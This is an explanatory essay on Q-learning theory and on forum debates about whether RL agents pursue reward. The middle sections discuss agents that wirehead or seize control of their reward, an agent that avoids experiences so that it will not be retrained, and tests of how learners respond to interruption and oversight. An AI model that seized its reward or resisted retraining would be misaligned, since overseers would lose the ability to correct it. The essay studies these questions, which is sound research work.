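The top row is the ordinary Q-learning maximum, and the bottom row is Expected Sarsa's average over the pooled log. *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q learning* (2017) describes standard Q-learning as the limit at zero temperature. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) notes that the soft update comes to resemble the hard one as rewards grow.

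The equivalence comes from rearranging the formula for the Boltzmann policy. Writing π̄ for the reference policy:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + τ × log[π(a | s) / π̄(a | s)]

A table of Q-values therefore contains a value for each state and a policy, added together. Soft Q-learning adjusts Q to reduce the squared difference between Q and its target. If we substitute the right-hand side for Q and average over actions drawn from the Boltzmann policy, the gradient of that squared error splits into two parts:

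gradient of the Q-learning error = −τ × (policy gradient) + (gradient of the error in V)

The learner moves down the gradient of its error, so the minus sign makes it move up the policy gradient. The second part trains the state values, which actor–critic methods also do. So the Q-learner makes the same update, on average, as an actor–critic learner with the right weighting.

Schulman and colleagues prove that the expected updates are equal at a given moment, for the regularised problem, when the agent learns on-policy by drawing actions from its own current Boltzmann policy. Individual updates can still differ because of sampling. If the data come from the factory robot instead, one-step soft Q-learning still has a valid target, but the averaging step in the derivation no longer holds, and the update is no longer the policy gradient. The result therefore doesn't address whether an agent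 can learn optimal values from another agent's bad behaviour.

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* explains that the separate term for V is needed because the policy gradient can't determine a constant added to every Q-value in a state. Such a constant leaves behaviour unchanged, as with the lunch robot's preferences.

Schulman and colleagues tested the equivalence on Atari games by replacing the update in A2C, an actor–critic program, with a Q-learning update and leaving the rest of the program unchanged. The learning curves were almost identical in most games. At their temperature of 0.01, the exact equivalence gives the value error a weight of 100, which made both methods unstable, so the researchers rescaled the gradients to restore A2C's usual weight of 0.5.

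"Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning" tries to explain why deep Q-learning often plays well even though its estimated values are very inaccurate. It suggests, as a partial explanation, that Q-learning may in effect be doing policy-gradient updates. If that's right, good play by a Q-learner is weak evidence that its network contains anything close to Q*.

### When the agent's choice is not what happens

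All the theorems so far assume that the agent's chosen action is the one that takes place. Langlois and Everitt drop this assumption. In their model, the agent chooses actions using its policy, but a separate rule may replace them. They call the agent's policy the virtual policy and the policy that describes the resulting actions the empirical policy. The two could differ because of a worn motor, a safety constraint, or the compression of a policy to fit on cheaper hardware.

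Several definitions of what a learner is looking for are equivalent in an ordinary world but are no longer equivalent when the agent's actions are modified. Suppose a steering fault at junction B turns the agent right nine times in ten, whatever it chose, and the learner records the turns the agent actually made. Turning left still earns 10, turning right again earns 0, and stopping at S earns 2.

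| Objective | How it treats the next action | Algorithm | Value of "go" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | The best-looking action | Q-learning | 9 |
| Virtual policy value | The action the agent's own policy would choose | Virtual Sarsa | 9 |
| Empirical policy value | The action that really happens | Empirical Sarsa | 0.9 |
| Reward maximisation | Compares whole policies by the return they earn | Evolution strategies | None stored |

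The first two objectives don't include the rule that modifies actions. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the optimal values of the unmodified world if every state–action pair actually occurs infinitely often. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values if, in addition, its exploration fades to zero. These values are optimal for a world in which the steering works, so at the junction both learners keep going to B and choosing left. They earn 0.9 on average, less than half of what they would get by stopping.

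Empirical Sarsa uses the action actually executed next in its target, so it learns that B is a poor place to be and stops at S. It still evaluates each current action as if that action were certain to happen, and accounts only for later modifications. It may also have no policy to converge to. In one counterexample, the environment executes the agent's choices unless its policy picks one particular action with probability 1, in which case it substitutes a bad action. That particular action looks best until the policy always chooses it, so no policy is greedy with respect to its own values.

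In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues saw Q-learning ignore such modifications and Sarsa account for them, and they suspected that the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning was the cause. Langlois and Everitt reject this explanation because virtual Sarsa is on-policy and converges to the same values as Q-learning. Virtual Sarsa could be called off-policy, since the policy in its target isn't the one producing the data, but I don't think the label matters much. Under either definition, you can predict which values a learner converges to from which policy supplies the next action in its target.

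Langlois and Everitt's whisky experiment shows the effect in a grid four squares wide and two high, a smaller version of one that Leike and colleagues designed. The agent has to reach a goal with a bottle of whisky on its path. Moving over the bottle earns a small reward, but from then on a random move replaces the agent's choice 90% of the time. These random moves are biased away from the goal, with a 40% chance each of down and left and a 10% chance each of up and right. A drunk agent that chooses "right" therefore goes right only 19% of the time and left 36% of the time. Langlois and Everitt discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step and capped each episode at 100 steps.

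The trained Q-learning and virtual Sarsa agents headed for the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy, which searches among whole policies for ones that earn more, avoided it. Langlois and Everitt report that each algorithm behaved the same way in every run, although the main text and the appendix differ on whether there were 15 runs or 10. Q-learning treats the whisky as extra reward with no downside, because its target after drinking is calculated as if the best move will happen.

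Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky if it recorded the move the agent chose instead of the move that was carried out, because the stumbling would then be part of how the world responds to that choice. At the junction, the same change would lower the value of choosing "left" from 10 to 1, and the Q-learner would stop at S. This works only if the modification depends on the agent's policy in the current state alone. Langlois and Everitt also ran tests involving interruption and oversight, and the algorithms' behaviour again depended on the objective behind the update.

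Policy-gradient methods don't always avoid this problem. In another experiment, the agent chose among three arms worth 1, 0 and −1, and the environment was more likely to give it the arms its policy made unlikely. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa learned to choose the best arm with certainty, so they mostly got the other two and earned −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy learned to put most of its probability on the worst arm and earned 0.55. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, split its probability between the arms worth 1 and 0 and did worst, at −0.54. Langlois and Everitt don't fully explain its behaviour.

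### When the world responds to the policy

Sometimes an agent's actions are carried out unaltered, but the world reacts to its policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. If the car switched at random between careful and aggressive days, other drivers couldn't tell which kind of day it was, and careful driving might do better in the data. Once everyone knows that the car is always careful, they may cut in front of it, and careful driving then brings less reward.

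The name "Newcomblike" comes from a puzzle in decision theory. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one, which always contains some money. A predictor has put money in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. In the version Bell and colleagues use, the predictor responds to the probabilities in the agent's policy. If the policy takes one box with probability p, then taking one box earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5.

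Taking both boxes is always 5 better for any fixed p, so a value-based learner shifts towards it. But the average return of the policy as a whole is

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

which is highest when p is 1. The best policy takes one box and earns 10, while the learner drifts to taking both and earns 5. Its values are accurate for the policy it ends up with. They just don't contain the fact that a different policy would have changed the boxes.

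Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a learner's policy becomes greedy in the limit and its values become accurate for any policy it settles on, then it can only settle on a *ratifiable* policy, meaning that every action the policy takes has the highest value given that the agent follows that policy. Given enough exploration, suitable step sizes and a world that responds continuously to the policy, the result covers Q-learning, Sarsa and Expected Sarsa, so being off-policy doesn't cause or prevent the failure.

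A ratifiable policy can also be the best one. In a variant of Death in Damascus, the agent picks one of two cities while an opponent who knows its probabilities tries to meet it. The only ratifiable policy, going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, is also the best. Agents that chose by softmax reliably found it when the experimenters lowered the temperature slowly enough. An agent that nearly always takes the action that looks best can't settle on such a mixture and never converges. Bell and colleagues prove that even softmax learners of this kind fail to converge on some other problems.

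The paper leaves policy gradients to future work, but the box problem is simple enough to work out how they would behave. Taking both boxes always does better than the policy's average, so the standard update would also shift the policy towards taking both. A method that compared the returns of whole policies would instead find p = 1, the policy that always takes one box.

### What a limit leaves out

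The limits are a poor guide to what an agent learns in a finite time. Suppose a single state has one action, which earns no reward and leads back to the same state, so the optimal value is 0. If the first estimate is 10, γ = 0.9 and the step size is 1/n, which satisfies the theorem, the estimate is still about 2.35 after a million updates and takes about five billion to fall below 1. A constant step size of 0.5 doesn't satisfy the theorem, but it brings the estimate below 1 in 45 updates. It works here because the example has no noise that smaller steps would need to average out.

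The exploration schedule has a similar problem. An agent that explores with probability 1/n on its nth visit to a state will try every action there infinitely often, but it makes only about 14 random moves in the first million visits. With a dozen actions to choose from, it could easily miss one.

Experimenters therefore tend to break the conditions on purpose. Langlois and Everitt kept exploration at 10% throughout, although their theorem for virtual Sarsa requires it to fade, and reported that this made no difference to the final policies in their worlds. In one grid, learning with a 1/n step size was so slow that they used a constant step size of 0.1 instead. The results of such experiments can match a theorem's prediction, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

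The distance to Q* also doesn't show how well a half-trained agent behaves. At the original junction, a greedy agent makes the best choice at S as soon as its estimate for "go" passes 2, long before the estimate reaches 9. Small errors can also lose a lot of reward when actions are nearly tied. If every estimate is within 1 of its true value, a greedy agent can lose up to 2 at each step by picking the wrong action, which can add up to 20 when γ = 0.9.

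## Arguments about whether learning optimal values makes an agent pursue reward

The convergence theorems don't cover what an agent will do when it encounters a source of reward that was never in its data, such as the unlocked tablet in the corridor. AI safety researchers have argued about this for over a decade, mostly on the online forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They usually discuss reinforcement learning as a whole, but several of their arguments depend on whether the agent has learned values, and a few depend on whose behaviour it learned them from.

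### Bostrom's argument from evaluation functions

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a learner that gradually builds an evaluation function, which assigns values to states, state–action pairs or policies. His example is a program that learns backgammon by improving its evaluation of board positions. Bostrom thinks the program is learning only how useful each position is for getting reward, not what to value. He argues that, insofar as such an agent has a final goal, that goal is always to maximise future reward. Because reward reaches the agent as a special kind of input, an agent that understands the world well enough may find that it can take control of the input directly. This is known as wireheading, and Bostrom considers it a likely outcome.

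The first step describes value-based learning accurately. The lunch robot's estimate for crossing the road rose from 3 to 4.2 because the market seemed likely to lead to a good score. But the first step also describes Sarsa, and Bostrom's definition explicitly includes the values of policies, so if his argument works, it also works for on-policy value learners.

The second step is weaker. The constant element is the use of reward in each update. If the updates stop, reward no longer influences the agent. A robot with a frozen table would keep buying noodles even if the worker started scoring them 0.

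The last step depends on how the agent uses its model of the world to evaluate actions. Suppose the lunch robot can predict that typing on the tablet will enter a 10. If it also predicts rewards and plans by adding them up, it gives typing a value of 10 and types. If it instead scores the predicted situation with its learned evaluation function, standing at a tablet without any lunch could score very low. Bostrom's conclusion follows for the first design, but for the second it depends on how the evaluation function generalises. An ordinary Q-learner has no model of the world, so it can't predict what typing will do.

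Turner (2024) quoted Bostrom's passage in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* and called it nonsense, because he thinks reinforcement learning doesn't produce agents that seek to maximise reward. Some commenters defended Bostrom. One pointed out that Bostrom had specified which algorithms he meant, and that they learned evaluation functions. Another read him as describing a system that learns while it acts and maximises long-term consequences, and thought people would want both properties in an AI that had to defend against other AIs. I think both readings of Bostrom are fair, but neither explains why the evaluation function would give a high value to the tablet.

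A third commenter, who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, gave a reason to think that off-policy methods are special, writing that some of them are well described as having a component that maximises "reward". The most celebrated systems of the mid-2010s were probably DQN and AlphaGo, a program that beat top professionals at Go, and both contain a component that searches for actions that maximise a learned objective. The commenter therefore found it understandable to expect advanced AI to maximise reward explicitly, but thought this had turned out to be wrong, since nearly everyone was using policy gradients to train the leading language models.

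"Searches" covers two different processes here. AlphaGo explores many possible continuations before each move. DQN runs its network once to get a number for each available action, then takes the action with the largest number. A policy network also produces one number per action and can be run the same way. In the regularised problem from the previous section, with a uniform reference policy, both networks give the same action, because the action with the highest value is also the most probable. So if taking the largest number makes DQN pursue reward, it must make a policy network pursue reward too.

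DQN's learned values also have a scale. If the worker doubled every score, a Q-learner's estimate for noodles would go from 10 to 20. A policy-gradient update contains the product α × (G − b), so doubling the returns and the baseline while halving α would leave every update the same. One could not tell from the finished policy whether noodles had earned 10 or 20. For this reason, another commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* described reward in REINFORCE as a multiplier on the learning rate. In Q-learning, reward is part of the target, so the learned values keep its scale, but the same is true of Sarsa.

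### Turner's argument that reward shapes the agent

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, it would rather get the reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza without getting the reward. The definition is about behaviour, so the agent doesn't need an explicit representation of reward or a procedure that searches for it.

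Turner argues that in an update, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". When you're out with friends and bite into a pizza, for example, the taste triggers reward in your brain, which then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite. These might include the thought that the shop was nearby, or that a slice close to your mouth is for biting. Most of these thoughts aren't about reward, so Turner concludes that strengthening them doesn't make you care about reward.

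Turner then imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever computations the robot used to recognise and move the rubbish. If the robot later discovered that the button causes this strengthening, pressing it would make the robot more inclined to press buttons, which would not serve a robot that cares about rubbish. According to Turner, an agent would most directly become a reward optimizer by initially making some decisions because of reward and having training extend that habit.

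A greedy Q-learner might seem to make decisions because of reward from the start, since it chooses every action by comparing numbers that were trained to predict reward. Turner's own premises probably allow no better argument for a difference. But the comparison is a fixed line in the program, and learning changes only the network that computes the numbers. That network is in much the same position as the rubbish robot. It can learn to give a high number to holding rubbish near a bin using only features of rubbish and bins, with no representation of the trainer or the button. If the button later comes into view, its value depends on how the network generalises from those features.

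Turner doesn't claim that reward can never become a goal. He expects generally intelligent agents to have weaker, secondary values related to reward, and he allows that the choice of algorithm might matter. In September 2023 he added a note saying that the post addresses model-free policy gradients, such as PPO and REINFORCE. Model-free learners don't learn to predict the consequences of their actions. Q-learning is also model-free, but it isn't a policy gradient, so it falls outside the post's stated scope. In a later exchange Turner said that only his analysis was limited to model-free policy gradients, and that he thought the lesson applied more widely.

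### If the convergence theorems applied to people

*Reward is not the optimization target* discusses one value-based method, value iteration, the repeated sweep over a table from the previous section. Turner supposes that a drug on the other side of the world would be extremely rewarding. Each sweep passes the drug's value back by one step, until it reaches your current state and setting off to get the drug looks like the best action. With γ = 0.9, a reward of a million received on the hundredth step from now is worth about 30 today, three times as much as the noodles. If the theorems applied to you, your learning algorithm would make you an addict.

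Turner concludes that the conditions of the theorems about learning optimal values don't hold in the real world. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself, so a sensible agent wouldn't explore that way. It would have no more reason to try wireheading than to try a fatal action, so he thinks the theorems don't apply "even in spirit".

He is right about the conditions, but the argument also implies that an agent that met them would be a reward optimizer by his definition. If a tabular Q-learner had tried the tablet often enough, and the tablet gave more reward than lunch, then under its greedy policy it would type on the tablet and leave the lunch at the market. We could predict this without knowing anything about its motives. It remains uncertain how far an agent can fall short of the conditions and still be a reward optimizer.

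Off-policy learning does make a difference here, because a Q-learner can learn the value of the drug from a record of someone else taking it. The agent in Turner's argument explores for itself and is safe from the drug because it never tries it. If an AI might press its reward button by accident early in training, Turner suggests keeping the button away from it until it can predict the effects of pressing it. With a Q-learner, the engineers would also have to keep such accidents out of the log it learns from. The factory robot's log, for example, included accidental knocks of the tablet.

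Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented on *Reward is not the optimization target* that deep reinforcement learning typically uses gradient descent to find policies that get a lot of reward. Turner replied that this describes a plain policy gradient but not DQN. A DQN learner reduces the errors in its value estimates, and those errors depend on what is in the replay buffer. The buffer depends on the policy, which depends on earlier updates, so the quantity being reduced keeps changing. The agent also can't learn from experiences missing from its buffer. Turner was therefore using DQN as an example of training that increases reward less directly than a policy gradient does, not conceding that it produces reward optimizers.

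Turner illustrated the point with an agent that has always received a reward of 1 for eating raspberries and now faces a maze containing a blueberry that would give a reward of 100. If the agent explores only by following its own policy, it may never enter the maze. If it also understands its own training, it has a reason to stay out, because eating the blueberry would retrain it to seek blueberries and it would then collect fewer raspberries. Jacob Cannell objected that an agent able to predict this retraining must already be able to predict the reward, so any sensible agent with a model of the world would go for the blueberry. He was willing to bet that EfficientZero, a program that plans using a learned model and learned values, would go for it, but he didn't report a test. Turner compared the agent to people who avoid a vice because they can see where it leads. People did this long before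 anyone knew about reward circuits in the brain.

This defence works only while the agent controls its own data. A Q-learner trained on a log of another agent going through the maze will learn the value of the blueberry without having chosen whether to enter the maze itself. With γ = 0.9, a blueberry 43 steps away is still worth more than a single raspberry now, so an agent that acts greedily on these values will go into the maze. The log makes the agent value this blueberry, but it doesn't follow that the agent would value any other new source of reward.

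### Whether training selects for reward-seeking

Christiano's main argument doesn't depend on the choice of algorithm. He compares an agent that chooses actions it expects to lead to reward with one that tries to complete the task. If both understand the world well, the first will tend to get more reward wherever the two aims differ, so he expects gradient descent to select it over time. The aims will differ even in ordinary training, because practical reward signals are imperfect, so reward-seeking can have an advantage even if the agent never discovers a hidden button.

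Turner thinks the argument proves too much, because evolution selected people for genetic fitness, but people don't generally set out to maximise it. He also points out that selection for reward is equally selection for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Christiano considered the comparison with people weak evidence, because a lot goes on in human brains besides reinforcement learning. He added that people do seem to have a fairly strong desire for healthy descendants.

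Suppose the worker gives the same noodles an extra half-point when they come in a nice box. A robot that pursues only good lunches earns 10 if it ignores the box, and a robot that pursues the score earns 10.5. A greedy Q-learner needs only a few boxed lunches in an old log to learn that the box adds half a point, and it will then choose the box every time. A policy-gradient learner would shift in the same direction, but more slowly if it seldom tried the box. So learning optimal values can make an agent more sensitive to small flaws in the reward. But the Q-learner has learned only that boxed noodles are worth 10.5, which it could do without any general tendency to look for whatever raises the score.

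In a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Lukas Finnveden suggested when an agent might come to pursue reward. He found it plausible that an agent would keep some other goal if reward and the task differed only in extreme cases, such as the AI seizing control of its reward, but less plausible if small differences were everywhere. An AI trained on human ratings, for instance, can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. It can learn one habit to please a single rater who likes boxes, but with thousands of raters and tasks, predicting the rating could be simpler than storing all the habits. Turner similarly concedes in the post itself that a broad mix of tasks might strengthen reward-based thinking, because reward is what the tasks have in common, but he adds that such a mix selects equally hard for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

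The order of learning might also matter. Steve Byrnes, who models the human brain partly as a reinforcement learner, described an agent whose first few experiences strongly correlate reward with completing the task. It might come to want either or both. If it wants to complete the task and understands its situation by then, it can avoid experiences that would make it want reward instead. Richard Ngo added that incomplete exploration could leave an agent with goals other than reward even if it wasn't deliberately avoiding anything. As with the raspberries, both replies are less convincing when an agent learns from a fixed log that someone else chose.

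Other commenters disagreed about whether gradient descent could produce reward-seeking. Wei Dai proposed giving the agent its reward as an input. A curious agent would notice that the number changed with its behaviour, and would eventually consider trying to increase it. Even if it decided against this at first, a slight change to the network that reversed the decision would raise the expected reward, so training should favour that change. Quintin Pope replied that the training algorithm can't take account of this gain in advance, because if the agent never acts on the idea, its data contain nothing to reinforce. Matthew Gray thought there would be a gradient anyway, since the network's parameters already determine to some degree how strongly it aims for reward. Oliver Sourbut suggested that Pope was thinking of actions the agent had never tried, which training can reinforce only through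 generalisation from other actions.

An untried action can still affect what a Q-learner learns, because the maximum in its update includes the network's estimate for that action. If the estimate is too high, the agent may try the action and discover the error, but a learner with only a fixed log can't check. The error could make an agent seek something that earns no reward, so it gives little reason to expect the agent to pursue reward.

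### Learning a procedure that follows reward

The writer Gwern Branwen argues that we can't tell from the training algorithm whether an agent will pursue reward, because even a policy gradient can produce something that optimises reward. He imagines a network that chooses between two levers, only one of which gives reward. The network is trained with REINFORCE, gets no input, and learns to pull the left lever. If the experimenter stops training and swaps the levers, it keeps pulling the left one and gets no reward. This is the kind of agent Turner describes, since training gave it a habit that used to earn reward.

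Now suppose the network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, and the levers swap from time to time during training. After a swap, the trained network will pull the wrong lever a few times and then switch to the other, even though its weights are frozen. Gwern interprets this to mean that REINFORCE, which has no model of the environment, has produced an inner procedure that does have a model and uses it to maximise reward.

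A numerical example shows why training would favour this. Suppose the good lever gives a reward of 1 on 80% of pulls and the bad one on 20%, and there is a 1% chance of a swap after each pull. A network that always pulls left averages 0.5 per pull, because its lever is the bad one half the time. A player who knew these rates and had been winning steadily would change levers after three losses in a row. Each loss multiplies the odds that the current lever is the bad one by four, and three losses are just enough to outweigh the small initial chance of a swap. This player would average over 0.7 per pull. If a network with a memory can find anything close to this strategy, the policy gradient will favour it over always pulling left.

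Gwern seems right that you can't tell what a trained network does from the label on its outer algorithm. The network with a memory responds to changes in reward, while an agent following a frozen table of optimal values from before the swap would keep choosing the old lever. The adaptive network was trained by a policy gradient on its own behaviour, so it needed neither learned values nor off-policy data.

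It is less clear that this network pursues reward in general. It may have learned to use rewards to tell which lever to pull, which is enough for levers but wouldn't lead it to a tablet in a corridor. Gwern notes that once the network has solved the problem, a rule that takes little compute could replace it by changing levers when recent rewards are too low. This example also has no task apart from getting reward, so it can't provide the choice in Turner's definition.

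One commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* argued that greater capability would lead agents to pursue reward. On this view, if training leads agents to learn algorithms, strong agents will do better by learning ones that adapt to increase reward in different cases. This combines Gwern's argument with Christiano's, and it is most convincing when the training tasks vary so much that no narrower rule would work.

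Turner's replies to Gwern mainly concerned search. The two disagreed about AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which looks ahead through possible moves and uses a neural network to evaluate the resulting positions. Turner holds that AlphaZero doesn't optimise for reward, because its strength comes mostly from the learned evaluation, which may favour things that were correlated with reward in the past. He agrees that a system does optimise for reward if most of its power comes from searching directly on the reward, but he points out that AlphaZero was still extremely good without its search. Gwern regards the network as a cache that reduces the computation search needs. He argues that with enough search the system would reach the ends of games, find the true results and correct the network's mistakes. He notes that Go programs of this type give up territory when they are ahead to make victory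 more certain, as you would expect from systems rewarded for winning regardless of the margin.

Their style of play is good evidence that these programs aren't just trying to gain territory. But it can't distinguish pursuing reward from trying to win, because in Go the reward is for winning. The two would differ if the scoring program had a bug. If AlphaZero's search reached the end of a game and read the result from the faulty scorer, it would choose moves that exploited the bug. If the search stopped earlier and relied on the network, it would do so only once the network had learned about the bug. Turner's criterion is how much of the decision comes from searching on reward. DQN does no search of this kind, so the criterion would group it with a policy network, even though it learns off-policy and takes a maximum over actions.

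In 2025 Turner changed his mind about part of his argument. In the original post he had considered why an early agent wouldn't think "putting trash away will lead to reward" and have that thought strengthened. He replied by asking why it wouldn't equally think that putting rubbish away would lead to the wall being blue. He wrote in 2025 that he hadn't understood in 2022 that pretraining, in which a language model first learns to predict large amounts of text, could supply thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning began. He now thought that training on human feedback might well reinforce those thoughts, but he still regarded this as a question for experiments. The change removes an assumption behind the pizza and rubbish examples, for both on-policy and off-policy training.

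### The coin at the right-hand end

People making these arguments often treat three properties as one: taking the action with the highest estimate, having estimates that track reward, and pursuing reward. Researchers could test for each property with a different change to the agent or its environment.

| Property | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest estimate | Change an estimate by hand and see whether the agent's choice changes |
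| Has estimates that track reward | Change where reward comes from and see whether the estimates still predict it |
| Pursues reward | Let an agent that understands both options choose between reward without the task and the task without reward |

A Q-learner with random, untrained estimates can pass the first test, but it fails the second. The lunch robot that ran Q-learning while the factory policy controlled its movements passed the second test but failed the first. If the worker changed the scores, its estimates would eventually follow, but they had no effect on what it did. Even when an agent takes the action with the highest estimate and its estimates predict reward perfectly throughout training, the question of whether it pursues reward can remain open.

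Suppose an agent plays levels of a game in a corridor of eleven squares, numbered 0 to 10 from left to right. It starts on square 5 and can step left or right. In every training level, a coin lies on square 10, and stepping onto it gives a reward of 10 and ends the level. With γ = 0.9, stepping right from square 5 has an optimal value of 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56. Stepping left has an optimal value of 5.31, because the agent then has to come back.

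A network could compute these values from the distance to the coin or from the distance to the right-hand end. In training the two distances are always equal, so both methods give exactly the optimal values for every square and action. They give different values once we move the coin to square 2.

| Level and method | Step left from square 5 | Step right from square 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin at 10, either method | 5.31 | 6.56 |
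| Coin at 2, distance to the coin | 8.10 | 6.56 |
| Coin at 2, distance to the right-hand end | 5.31 | 6.56 |

One agent goes left and gets the coin, while the other goes right and gets nothing. Both learned Q* perfectly for the levels they trained on, and both take the action with the highest estimated value.

The maximising target doesn't favour either method, because the temporal-difference error is zero for both in the training levels. More data from those levels wouldn't help, even if it came from random behaviour that covered every square. It would show what happens when an agent goes the wrong way, but the coin would still be at the right-hand end. What the network learns will depend on other things, such as its architecture, its starting weights and which features are easiest to learn. Finding the right-hand end may well be easier than recognising a coin. The same ambiguity arises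 for a policy-gradient learner, since "go to the coin" and "go right" are the same policy in training.

Data from a level with the coin elsewhere would distinguish the two explanations. Suppose another agent's log includes a step left from square 3 onto a coin at square 2. The method based on the right-hand end predicts 4.30 for this step, but the reward is 10, so the error is 5.70 and the network has to change. A Q-learner could get this correction from the log even if its own policy always went right. An on-policy learner that kept training in the new level would also get an error when it reached the right-hand end and received no reward, but it would still have to find the coin. Off-policy learning helps here because it can use a wider range of data, but only if someone has collected data for which the two explanations predict different values.

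Even after this correction, we would know only that the agent's values follow the coin, because the coin and the reward still always go together. Separating them would require levels in which the coin gives no reward and something else, perhaps a plain grey switch, gives a reward of 10. If the agent has never seen the switch give reward, its choice of the coin could mean that it prefers coins or just that it hasn't learned that the switch gives reward. If we let it learn about the switch first, a Q-learner will come to give the switch a value of 10 and the coin a value of 0, and will go to the switch. It would then pass a behavioural test for pursuing reward, but it would do so because training had taught it the value of that particular switch. A stricter test would have to inform the agent about the switch without rewarding it for using it, and an ordinary Q-learner cannot take in such information.

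## What goes wrong when optimal values are estimated by a neural network

Both networks in the corridor example had learned Q* exactly for their training levels, which real networks rarely do. The convergence theorem for Q-learning assumes a table, in which changing one entry doesn't affect the others. A neural network computes every value from the same parameters, so, as Liu points out, a single training step changes many estimates at once. Engineers accept this because no table could hold an entry for every possible Atari screen, and because a network can produce values for screens it has never processed. But some of those values will be wrong, and the maximum in the Q-learning target tends to select the ones that are too high.

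### The luckiest estimate wins

Suppose two actions in a state each have a true value of 0, and the learner independently estimates each as +1 or −1 with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average. The larger of the two is −1 only when both are −1, which happens one time in four, and +1 otherwise, so its average is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, although both actions are worth 0. With ten such actions, the average is 0.998. Researchers call this overestimation maximisation bias.

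Bootstrapping passes the error back to earlier states. If an action leads to this state with no immediate reward, its target averages 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the agent could instead stop and receive a guaranteed reward of 0.3, it should stop, but three in four learners would have a target of 0.9 for continuing and would choose that. The errors also accumulate over longer tasks. Suppose every state offers two actions, there are no rewards, and each estimate equals its target plus a new, independent error of +1 or −1. The average maximum M then satisfies M = 0.5 + 0.9M, so it settles at 5, although the true value is 0.

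The bias changes the greedy policy only when it is uneven, for instance because some states have more actions or noisier estimates than others.

*Double Q-learning*, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, and picks one at random to update at each step. When it updates Q₁, the target is

r + γ × Q₂(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q₁ in s′

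In the first example, the action with the highest Q₁ estimate still tends to be one that Q₁ overestimates. But if the errors in Q₂ are independent of those in Q₁, the Q₂ estimate for that action is +1 or −1 with equal chance, which averages to the correct value of 0. The method can also underestimate. If the two actions are truly worth 1 and 0, with the same errors as before, the ordinary maximum averages 1.25. The double estimate averages 0.75, because the worse action has the higher Q₁ estimate one time in four.

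DQN computes its targets with a *target network*, a copy of the main network that stays fixed for thousands of updates so that the targets don't move constantly. Double DQN uses the main network to choose the next action and the target network to evaluate it. According to *Learning to Play*, Double DQN's average score on 49 Atari games was about twice DQN's with the same settings, and about four times DQN's with tuned settings.

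However, the target network is an older copy of the main network, so the two share many of their errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two value functions that take their targets from each other and learn from different batches. Across 57 Atari games, this method reduced overestimation further than Double DQN and outperformed it on 47. In the main version, the two functions share every layer except the last, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

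Nagarajan and colleagues say that a network overestimates when its values exceed the return of its own greedy policy. Such values don't describe how well the agent will do, and they may not describe an optimal agent either, since they can exceed Q*.

### Choices that no single policy can combine

Taking the maximum over actions can mislead a learner even when the value estimates contain no noise. Q-learning chooses the action with the highest estimated value separately in each next state. A table can represent any combination of these choices, but a network with limited capacity can't, so its targets may assume a series of actions that no greedy policy it can represent could take. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018) call this delusional bias in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*.

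Their example has four states in a row and no discounting. "Forward" leads to the next state, except in state 4, where it ends the episode with a reward of 2. "Exit" ends the episode with no reward, except in state 1, where it earns 0.3 and has a one-in-ten chance of leading to state 4 instead of ending the episode. An agent that always goes forward earns 2. But this learner has only two adjustable parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, and computes its values as follows.

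| State | Value of "exit" | Value of "forward" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | θ₂ | 0.8θ₁ |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8θ₁ |
| 3 | 0 | −θ₁ |
| 4 | θ₂ | −θ₁ |

"Forward" has a higher estimated value than "exit" in state 2 only if θ₁ is positive, and in state 3 only if θ₁ is negative. No policy that is greedy with respect to these estimates can go forward in both states, so none can earn a return of 2. The best such policy exits in state 1 and goes forward if it lands in state 4, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. Setting θ₁ to −2 and θ₂ to 0.5 produces this policy.

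Q-learning moves away from that setting. The value of going forward from state 3 is correctly estimated there as 2, so the target for going forward from state 2 is also 2. The estimate for state 2 is 0.8 × (−2) = −1.6. The update raises θ₁ towards zero to close the gap, but this lowers the estimate for state 3 that the target came from. It also lowers the value of "forward" in state 4, where the policy depends on that value being high.

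Lu and colleagues show that if the agent acts at random half the time, Q-learning settles near θ₁ = −0.235 and θ₂ = 0.279. "Exit" then has the higher estimated value in state 4 as well as in state 1, and the greedy policy earns only 0.3. If the learner skips the inconsistent updates, it finds the policy that earns 0.5.

An unrestricted agent could earn 2 by going forward from state 2, so the target of 2 is correct in Q*, but it overstates what this agent could earn. Double Q-learning doesn't help, because the error doesn't come from a chance overestimate. A policy-gradient learner that uses complete returns avoids this mistake, because it learns only from what its own policy earned.

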